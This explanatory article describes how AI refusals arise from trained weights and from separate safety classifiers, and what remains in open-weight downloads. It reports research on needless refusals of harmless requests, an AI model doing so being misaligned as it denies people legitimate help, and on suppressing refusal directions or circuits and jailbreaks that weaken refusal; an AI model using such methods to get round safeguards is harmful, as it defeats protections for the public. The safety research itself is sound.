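# Where AI refusals come from: the model's own weights, separate filters, and what remains after open release

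## What are the parts of a deployed AI system, and which of them can refuse?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built around such a model but also include a lot of other software. Both decline some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. A refusal may come from the model, which learned during training to decline, or from a separate program that checks the conversation and cuts it off. In either case, it looks to the user like one decision by "the AI".

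While a company runs the whole product on its own servers, users have little reason to care whether the model or a separate program refused a request. The difference matters more once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because the separate programs normally aren't included. A model that seems safe in a product may be less safe as a download if its safety depended on those programs.

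A June 2026 launch shows how easily a model can be confused with the systems around it. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking because separate AI systems stopped it from responding. Mythos 5 runs with those cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5's test results therefore reflect the separate systems as well as the model.

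### Weights and the two stages of training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists about 117 billion weights for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models that the company published for download in August 2025.

Developers usually set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection, which for gpt-oss contained trillions of words and word fragments. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, uses tools and declines certain requests. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse during this second stage. This trained refusal is stored in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

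### The path of one request

A biologist asks a chatbot why her experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish part of the route such a message takes. OpenAI withholds some details because attackers could use them. The order of the steps varies between products, and some checks run at the same time as the model, so the sequence here is simplified.

The first part is the account, which shows the provider who sent the message and what that user has done before. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, the company can move a worrying account into a stricter configuration, cut off its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban it. OpenAI also gives life-sciences organisations it has vetted some help that other users do not receive.

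Next, an input classifier may examine the message. A safety classifier is a separate model that judges whether a request or a reply breaks a policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's own classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems. They run on every request to the Fable models. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they also cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A paper the biologist attached could therefore trigger a block even if her own question was harmless.

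Before the user's message reaches the model, the software puts a system prompt in front of it, which is a set of instructions from the provider. A developer who builds an app on the model can add instructions too. The user normally sees none of this text. A system prompt cannot block anything by itself. If a recipe app tells the model to discuss only cooking, the restriction works only as far as the model follows it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to put the system's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third when they conflict.

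Then the model produces its reply, which may be a trained refusal. The refusal looks like any other answer and consists of a few sentences declining to help, perhaps with a safer suggestion.

While the model is writing, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text, may also be running. OpenAI calls its probes "activation classifiers" and uses them in higher-risk cases. When the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check runs. The text then either resumes or stops.

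An output classifier examines what the model has written. OpenAI scans all of Astra's conversations in two steps. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. A slower model then classifies the reply using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. These monitors would probably block the reply to the biologist. OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of help that they restrict beyond what the model itself refuses, so without them the model might well have answered her.

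What she would see then depends on the product. On Fable 5.2, the current version of Anthropic's public model, a blocked biology question usually goes to a fallback model, the less capable Claude Opus 5. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. If she has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and she can edit her message or send it to the weaker model herself. Anthropic blocks some requests outright without sending them to a second model, including any attempt to extract the model's reasoning.

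A monitor can also stop longer tasks, in which the model acts as an agent and uses tools. OpenAI's monitor on Astra looks for actions the user did not authorise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the launch that when the monitor pauses a task, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before the work continues.

The last part is logging. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests. A log cannot stop the request it records, but it can help a provider stop later ones, since the provider needs some record of past behaviour before it can restrict an account.

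Developers who use Anthropic's API, the interface that connects other software to the model, can tell some of these stops apart. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds. If a classifier intervenes, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal" and details such as a policy category. If the input fails a validation check, the developer gets an error code. If the model itself declines, the developer gets ordinary text, so a developer who counts only coded refusals will miss those the model wrote.

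### Recall and false positive rate

Any classifier misses some harmful requests and flags some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless. It flags 18 of the harmful requests and 49 of the harmless ones, so its recall is 90% (18 of 20) and its false positive rate is 5% (49 of 980). Most of the requests it flags, 49 of 67, are harmless because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

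A classifier that flags requests more readily tends to catch more harmful ones but also flag more harmless ones. Results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra with its safeguards on, follow this pattern. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much of the change came from the model and how much from the filters.

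### What a download contains

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Stricter definitions of "open-source" also require releasing the training code and detailed information about the training data.

The file list of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, is a typical example. Fifteen large files hold the weights, about 65 gigabytes in all. Two folders hold the same weights in other formats, which brings the total to 196 gigabytes. The remaining files are small by comparison:

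- The tokenizer splits text into the pieces that the model works with.
- The chat template arranges a conversation in the format that the model met in training, with markers for who wrote each message.
- The configuration files tell other software how to load and run the model.
- The licence sets the legal terms. A separate usage policy takes up 201 bytes, or a sentence or two.
- The model card, which on Hugging Face is the README file, describes the model and how to use it.

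The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 with a folder of scripts in place of a standard chat template. Anyone who uses V4 through DeepSeek's own API is subject to the company's terms of service, while the permissive MIT licence covers the downloaded weights (DeepSeek, 2026).

The gpt-oss-120b files include no input classifier, probe, output classifier, account checks, fallback or logs. When someone downloads the model and asks it the biologist's question, the text passes only through the chat template, the tokenizer and the weights. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good home computer without any contact with OpenAI.

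OpenAI titled its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems in which gpt-oss runs. It adds that some of them will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. But nothing obliges a downloader to keep such safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release filters alongside a model, but users can easily disable them. The developer also cannot centrally monitor the copies or reliably take them back.

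The table sets out each layer as it stands in a typical release.

| Layer | Where it runs | Who can change it | Does it come with the download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Provider's servers | Provider | No |
| Input classifier | Provider's servers | Provider | No |
| System prompt | Provider's servers, as text that the model reads | Provider and app developers; after a download, whoever runs the model | The chat template has a place for it, which the person running the model can fill |
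| Trained refusal | Inside the model, wherever the model runs | Developer; after a download, anyone with a copy | Yes |
| Probe | Provider's servers, beside the model | Provider | No |
| Output classifier | Provider's servers | Provider | No |
| Fallback | Provider's servers, or the software of an API customer | Provider; users and API customers control some settings | No |
| Logging | Provider's servers | Provider | No |

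Only one row has a plain "yes", and anyone with a copy can change the part it describes. A model can also fail to give dangerous help because it does not know the answer. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of gpt-oss's training text. Any gaps this left in the model's knowledge stay in the released weights, but they are not refusals.

### Two meanings of "base model"

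Strictly speaking, a base model is the text predictor that exists before post-training. DeepSeek offers both a base model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, and the assistant made from it by post-training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Many people use "base model" more loosely, for whatever model lies underneath something else. AWS's *Key terminology*, a glossary for Amazon's cloud customers, defines a base model as a foundation model that a provider has packaged and made ready to use. A finished assistant with all its trained refusals fits that definition. On Hugging Face, the "base model" field on a model's page names the model that someone modified to make it. If a user alters gpt-oss-120b so that it no longer refuses, the altered copy can correctly list gpt-oss-120b as its base model, even though gpt-oss-120b learned to refuse in post-training. In conversation, people also use the term for the model inside a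 product, without the product's filters.

Confusion over the term "base model" leads to mistakes about what a company has released. A reader who hears that a company has published "the base model" behind its chatbot may conclude that the download never learned to refuse anything. If the company published the post-trained assistant, the download will refuse many requests, at least until someone modifies it. A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and expect DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base to refuse as DeepSeek's assistant does, although that model has not been post-trained.

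OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on Astra without the surrounding safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. Astra without its filters is still a post-trained model, and OpenAI trained it specifically to withhold forbidden biological, chemical and cybersecurity content. It would therefore be the same mistake to call these tests of "the base model" and credit the refusals to pretraining.

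## How does a base model learn to refuse, and what form does refusal take inside it?

In pretraining, a model's only task is to predict the next token, or piece of text. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss:

loss = −log p(the token that came next)

During training, a model's loss is about 4.6 when it gives the correct token a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 when that probability is 90%. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is harmful, so the model lowers it by predicting either a bread recipe or a threatening letter well. If someone gives a base model the first half of a set of dangerous instructions, it will tend to continue with something like the second half.

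### Base models that refuse a little

People in conversations sometimes say no, so when a document shows a user asking an assistant for something dangerous, a refusal is one plausible next line. To measure how often base models write that line, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions, formatted as messages to an assistant, to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. (The number before the B is the number of weights in billions.) They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their post-trained chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

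ChatGPT refusals posted on the web may explain why newer base models sound so much like chatbots when they refuse, but they can't explain all of the refusing. LLaMA 1 is the best check on ChatGPT's influence, because Meta collected its web data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, though its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. In the discussion under the post, a further test found that Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of the time. Readers also objected that modern "base" models are not pure predictors of web text. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and Alibaba had put instruction-following examples into the data for Qwen 2, the successor of the Qwen model in the test.

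In later tests, base models' refusal rates varied widely. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful questions, respectively. In Labunets (2026), *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, the base version of OLMo 2 1B, from the research institute Ai2, refused hardly any of 60 harmful requests. The tests used different questions and prompt formats, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. When a base model doesn't refuse, it may still fail to help, for example by repeating the question or wandering off the subject.

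The little refusal that base models show depends heavily on how the reply begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first few tokens of the reply and let the base version of Olmo 3 7B write the rest. They tested it on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. When the reply began with an apology, the model refused unsafe and safe requests alike, including a question about stopping a Python program. Two versions of another opening differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model gave harmful replies to 42.4% of the unsafe requests with one and 0.2% with the other.

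Wang and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to associations in the training text. Their strongest evidence comes from mathematics. In Olmo's training data, "okay" often opens a passage of careful reasoning. After they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout part of that data and retrained the model, opening a reply with "Chicken" also led to reasoning, and accuracy with that opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. For refusal they offer only a correlation, in that the model's internal activity after an apology resembled its activity on refusals in the training data.

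Some researchers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as dialogues in which one speaker declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a base model pretrained in the ordinary way produced harmful completions in 9.89% of cases on one test, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions whose pretraining included reflections on safety. A model described as a "base model" may therefore already have had some safety training.

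Outsiders can run such tests only if the developer publishes the base model. Ai2, unusually, has released a version of OLMo 2 1B from after each stage of training. Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba have published base versions of models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3, and DeepSeek did the same for V4-Pro. OpenAI released no base version of gpt-oss, so nobody outside the company can directly measure how often it refused before post-training.

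### Three ways to train refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, write a good reply to each, and continue training on the pairs. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the model is now trained to predict a refusal whenever the request is harmful. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* describes one such public collection, CoCoNot. Its replies range from a flat refusal to an admission that the model cannot do the task, and some only add a disclaimer about possible errors.

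Ai2 warns that such training can make models refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of the problem to the wording of the training examples. The refusals in these examples typically have two parts, a stock statement and a rationale. They found that the stock statement led models to rely on superficial cues, so a model may decline "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because of the word "shoot". Models trained on the rationales alone refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe.

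Preference training uses two replies to each request, one that the developer prefers and one that the developer rejects. For a harmful request the preferred reply is usually the refusal. There are several formulas for this. Odds ratio preference optimization, or ORPO, has one of the simpler ones:

loss = −log P(preferred) − λ · log σ( log [ odds(preferred) / odds(rejected) ] )

- P is the probability that the model gives to a reply, averaged per token so that long replies don't count as unlikely merely because they are long.
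- The first term, −log P(preferred), is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred reply.
- The odds of a reply are P / (1 − P), so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1.
- σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here its output is close to 1 when the preferred reply has much better odds than the rejected one.
- λ sets how much the comparison counts beside the first term.

If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5, the odds are 0.25 and 1, σ is 0.2, and with λ at 0.1 the loss is about 1.77. If training swaps the two probabilities, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.72. The first term of the loss rewards the model for writing refusals, and the second for preferring them to the harmful answer.

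The third method trains the model to reason about a request before it answers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a version called deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the content of a safety policy and has it work through that policy in its reasoning. The training examples then contain an argument for the decision to answer or refuse, as well as the decision itself.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared the three approaches by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B with each: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning, and ORPO. The fine-tuning data mixed 4,000 safety-related prompts with 16,000 harmless ones, so that the models would also learn to be useful. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of 420 harmful requests, most of them disguised in some way, that drew a harmful answer.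 The second is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

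Of the three methods, plain fine-tuning left the most harmful answers in all three models. It also caused the most needless refusals in each, which fits what Kim and Kim found about stock phrases. Reasoning looks best in Gemma, where needless refusals almost vanished. But the Gemma model trained with reasoning gave harmful answers to 38.6% of a separate set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, compared with 3.4% for the ORPO version. The reasoning can also be wrong, as in one example where the Llama version argued in writing that a request for misinformation was safe and then complied.

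Some of the difference between ORPO and the other methods may come from the training data. ORPO needs a rejected reply for each prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts. They also counted needless refusals by matching stock phrases, which can miss refusals that a base model words differently.

### The refusal direction

These figures describe behaviour. To see what training changes inside a model, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, activations change with every token. Each layer of OLMo 2 1B produces 2,048 activations for each token, which together mark a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map.

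A direction in this space is an arrow. If a model's activations for harmful requests cluster around one point and those for harmless requests around another, researchers call the arrow from the harmless point to the harmful point the refusal direction. A single number gives each request's position along it.

In 2024 interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, tested whether this direction causes refusal, since a model could register that a request is harmful without that affecting its reply. They used 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. As *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, suppressing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and amplifying it made models refuse even harmless ones. The models otherwise kept most of their abilities. Because the intervention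 worked both ways, the direction had to be part of what produces refusal. The result also suggested that refusal was fragile, and people have since drawn on this work to make copies of open models with refusal removed.

Kissane and colleagues used the same idea to test whether post-training creates this mechanism or base models already have it. They took the refusal direction from chat models and amplified it in the corresponding base models, which then refused over 88% of harmful requests. Suppressing it in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 nearly eliminated the refusals these models already made. They concluded that post-training had strengthened an existing mechanism in those two models. Suppressing the direction did not work in the LLaMA 1 base model, so its post-training may have changed more.

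*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison more systematically in four model families. It also found that a post-trained model's refusal direction works in its base model. But the base model's direction worked only weakly in the post-trained model, and the two directions pointed different ways. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed almost the same through post-training. A base model seems to have some machinery that can produce a refusal, and post-training seems to change what triggers it, which is a looser claim than saying that post-training only strengthens an existing tendency to refuse.

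Yu and colleagues searched their three base models for a refusal circuit, a small set of components that can produce refusals without the rest of the model, and found circuits that use less than 1% of each model's parameters. Switching off those components cut refusals to below 1% and raised the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random components had a much smaller effect. But repeated searches in one model found different circuits, which shared on average only 26% of their parts. The model has several overlapping ways to produce a refusal, so refusal can't be traced to one place in the weights.

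### Several directions, and a separate signal for harm

Later work found that more than one direction inside a model can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions instead of computing one from the difference between two averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of them. A cone is the set of all directions that lie between a few outer ones. Every direction within these cones affected refusal, and the cones had up to five dimensions.

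Several refusal directions could still reflect a single mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that even when two directions were at right angles, suppressing one could weaken the other in later layers. They therefore counted directions as independent only if suppressing either one left the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this stricter standard and still affected refusal. In the smallest Gemma model, suppressing more of them together had a larger effect, as one would expect if they belong to separate mechanisms. All the directions came from a search with the same target replies, so a more varied search could find a different number.

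Joad and colleagues asked whether a model refuses in different ways for different reasons. They examined 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and crime. Others concerned requests that the model could not fulfil or that left out necessary information, and one covered mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, each kind had its own direction. Most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

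Yet amplifying any of these directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Only the manner of refusal varied, with one direction producing appeals to policy and another a request for more context. Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to particular subjects and styles. Suppressing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the model still refused between 30% and 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety, which showed the limits of the shared core.

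So the 2024 result still describes what happens when someone intervenes on a model from outside, but it is too simple to explain how refusal is structured inside the model.

It also left open what the direction represents. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

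*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* shows that the two groupings come from separate signals, rather than from one signal that the model sometimes gets wrong. After a harmless request, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" or "No". Amplifying the harm direction tended to flip the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Amplifying the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same change makes a model refuse harmless requests when it answers them directly. A model can therefore refuse a request that it registers as harmless. It can also comply with a request that it registers as harmful, since some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place.

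Training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harm signal either. The model no longer refuses these requests, but it still distinguishes them from harmless ones. A later method, *HARC* (2026), fine-tunes models to link the separate harm and refusal signals, so that a model refuses more reliably when it detects harm.

### How the training method changes what is inside

If refusal comes largely from post-training, its internal form should depend on how developers did that training. Labunets gives the most detailed account of how this could happen. The argument begins with the first token of a refusal, where fine-tuning uses the loss from the start of this section, with p now the probability of that token. To reduce the loss, training pushes the final activations towards a fixed arrow that belongs to the token. If every training refusal starts with "I", as in "I'm sorry",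 every example pushes towards the same arrow.

Labunets measures how concentrated these pushes are with a quantity called stable rank. It is the squared strength of a set of changes, summed over all directions, divided by the squared strength of the strongest direction alone. If one direction carries everything, the stable rank is 1, and if four directions carry equal shares, it is 4. For the first tokens of the training refusals, the formula reduces to a simple one:

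stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first token)

Eighty refusals have a stable rank of 1 if they all begin with the same token, and 8 if they are split evenly among eight first tokens. The signal weakens and changes as it passes back through the layers, so the activations need not reach these values. In the finished OLMo 2 1B, the stable rank of the refusal activity was between about 1 and 3 across test sets of 60 prompts, so very few directions carried most of it.

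Labunets tested whether the wording causes the concentration by fine-tuning the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The questions stayed the same in every run, but the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Each run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, to keep the versions comparable. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and suppressing a single direction then removed fewer of the refusals.

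This makes it plausible that the single direction found in 2024 arose partly because the training refusals were so alike. The evidence comes from one small model and from refusals of harmless questions. Labunets did not study attacks on several directions at once and doubts that varying the wording of refusals would be a complete defence.

Labunets also followed the refusal direction through Ai2's published stages of OLMo 2 1B. Suppressing it made almost no difference to the base model, which rarely refused anyway. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly everything in the test, and a working refusal direction had appeared. The direction stayed roughly the same through later stages, which included preference training and reinforcement learning, but suppressing it had a larger effect than it did right after fine-tuning. The stages differ in both data and methods, so we can't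 tell from this comparison which caused the changes.

Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods more directly. In all three of their models, training moved the refusal direction away from its position in the base model, and the new position depended on the method. The directions produced by plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the one produced by fine-tuning with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, those first two methods produced a refusal signal that peaked in a band of layers past the middle of the network and then declined. With reasoning, the signal rose gradually across the layers and had no sharp peak.

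They also measured which components most influenced refusal. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token in place and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. In Llama, a single attention head had the most influence after plain fine-tuning. Training with reasoning shifted the influence to feed-forward blocks, and ORPO spread it among several of them. Gemma spread refusal evenly over its components under both plain fine-tuning and ORPO, while Qwen relied on feed-forward blocks under every method.

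The finding about directions is firmer than the ranking of components because it recurs in all three models. The ranking was unstable in several cases when Nguyen and colleagues resampled their data, most of all in Gemma. When they ran one Gemma model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts also switched from a refusal to an answer. All three models have 8 or 9 billion weights, so neither 2026 study shows what happens in the far larger models that leading developers now release.

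Nguyen and colleagues hoped to find a method that spreads refusal over many components, preserves the model's other abilities and allows small corrections afterwards. None of the three methods achieved all of this. Two models with similar refusal rates can differ in how their refusals work and in how easily someone could disturb them, so a developer who says only that a model "has been trained to refuse" leaves out important information.

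### Declining to use knowledge and lacking it

None of these methods requires the model to forget anything. In fine-tuning, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse harmful requests, and the model can learn to refuse without losing the facts it would need to answer.

Du and colleagues tested directly whether post-training disturbs stored facts. They gave a model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its activations at one layer and token with those from the true statement, and measured how far the answer shifted towards "true". Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the model uses the fact. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets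 of statements. Activations from the base model also still worked when inserted into the post-trained model, although post-training had added new ways of representing facts.

The experiment tested simple facts about cities, numbers and translations, so it doesn't show that a model keeps every detail of a dangerous procedure. Heavy post-training could in principle erase some knowledge. Still, the other results also suggest that models retain knowledge. When Yu and colleagues switched off less than 1% of a base model, it answered most of the harmful requests, so the rest of the model could already produce such answers. However, their test measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct.

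Refusal "in the weights" means that a model has a learned tendency to decline in certain circumstances. Post-training changes what the model does with its knowledge, but most of that knowledge remains in the same weights.

A model can learn to refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer. Suppose two models decline a question about a dangerous virus. One learned the relevant biology in pretraining, while the other never saw it because its developer had filtered it out of the training text. Both later learned to refuse, and their refusals may match word for word. If an unusual prompt or a change to the weights stops them from refusing, the first model can give a useful answer, but the second can only guess unless someone supplies the missing information. Counting refusals would not distinguish the two models, so finding out what a model knows requires a test in which it tries to answer.

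## How do separate filters and classifiers work?

A safety classifier has its own weights, separate from those of the model that produces trained refusals. It scores how likely part of a conversation is to break a policy. Other software compares the score with a threshold, then lets the exchange continue or stops it. The operator can move the threshold, retrain the classifier or switch it off without changing the model that users talk to.

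### Guard models trained on labelled examples

Most current classifiers are language models, according to *Opir* (2026), a paper on cheaper alternatives. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a version of Llama 2 7B trained to classify messages in a conversation. Its input contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the categories involved. Since the verdict is a single token, the model's probability for "unsafe" can serve as a score for deciding what to block. A homework app might block at 0.3 and a forum for adults at 0.9.

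For training data, Inan and colleagues took opening requests from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who test systems by attacking them, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses by hand, and three quarters of these went into training. In some examples the researchers deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the classifier would learn to apply only the listed categories.

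The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion weights, runs on a single graphics processor and accepts images as well as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to leave out the reply when they check a request, but to include the request as context when they check a reply.

The Allen Institute's WildGuard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Refusing a harmless question is harmless, so a classifier that only separates safe from unsafe text can't detect it. Rao, Han and colleagues trained WildGuard on 86,759 items, many written and labelled by GPT-4 (*WildGuard*, 2024). When people checked 500 of GPT-4's labels, they agreed with 92% of those on whether a request was harmful, 95% of those on whether a reply was a refusal and 82% of those on whether a reply was harmful. As a filter in front of a chatbot,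 WildGuard cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

Alibaba's Qwen team worked at a much larger scale, with 1.19 million training samples and models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The team needed many examples of unsafe replies, which post-trained models rarely write, so it generated them with a base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Base.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. To find such cases, the team trained a strict and a lenient classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and gave the label to items the two disagreed on. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

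This choice has a large effect on test scores. Researchers usually report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The largest Qwen3Guard model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat test, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test. The better mode changes because the people who labelled the two tests applied different standards. A gap of a few points between two guard models may therefore reflect a difference in policy more than in skill.

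More training data has improved guard models less than one might expect. *TRACE* (2026) lists a 2026 guard model trained on 2.8 million samples, about 200 times as many as the first Llama Guard. Yet in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a comparison from September, the two-year-old WildGuard scored 84.83 overall, just behind the paper's own model at 84.91 and ahead of Qwen3Guard at 82.75. The trade-off is that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flag more harmless prompts that look harmful. Llama Guard 3 and 4 correctly passed about 94% of such prompts but did worse on the main tests.

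Using a guard model means running a second language model, usually a small one. Encoder classifiers are even smaller, and they can only label text, not write it. One has 300 million weights, but according to *Opir*, such models lose some coverage and accuracy.

Guard models can also help train refusals. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning for a small chat model. With safety as the only reward, the model refused 96.6% of the time in testing. When the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of the replies as safe.

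### Classifiers that read a written policy

A guard model learns its policy from examples, so changing the policy normally requires new labels and more training. Llama Guard's category list allows some adjustment, but its training still reflects one set of rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a more flexible design. The operator supplies a written policy with the content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. The operator can read that reasoning and change the rules by editing the policy. For instance, a video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the same afternoon.

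OpenAI made the two gpt-oss-safeguard models by further training the gpt-oss models, and says they follow the approach of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its judgement matched a human expert's. This training still needs labelled cases, but they teach the model to apply policies in general. As a result, developers can give the existing model rules written as plain text, such as the set for protecting teenagers that OpenAI published in March 2026 (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

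OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy on a test where each item came with several policies and counted as correct only if the model got every one right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, Safety Reasoner 52.2% and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b 32.5%. Accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%.

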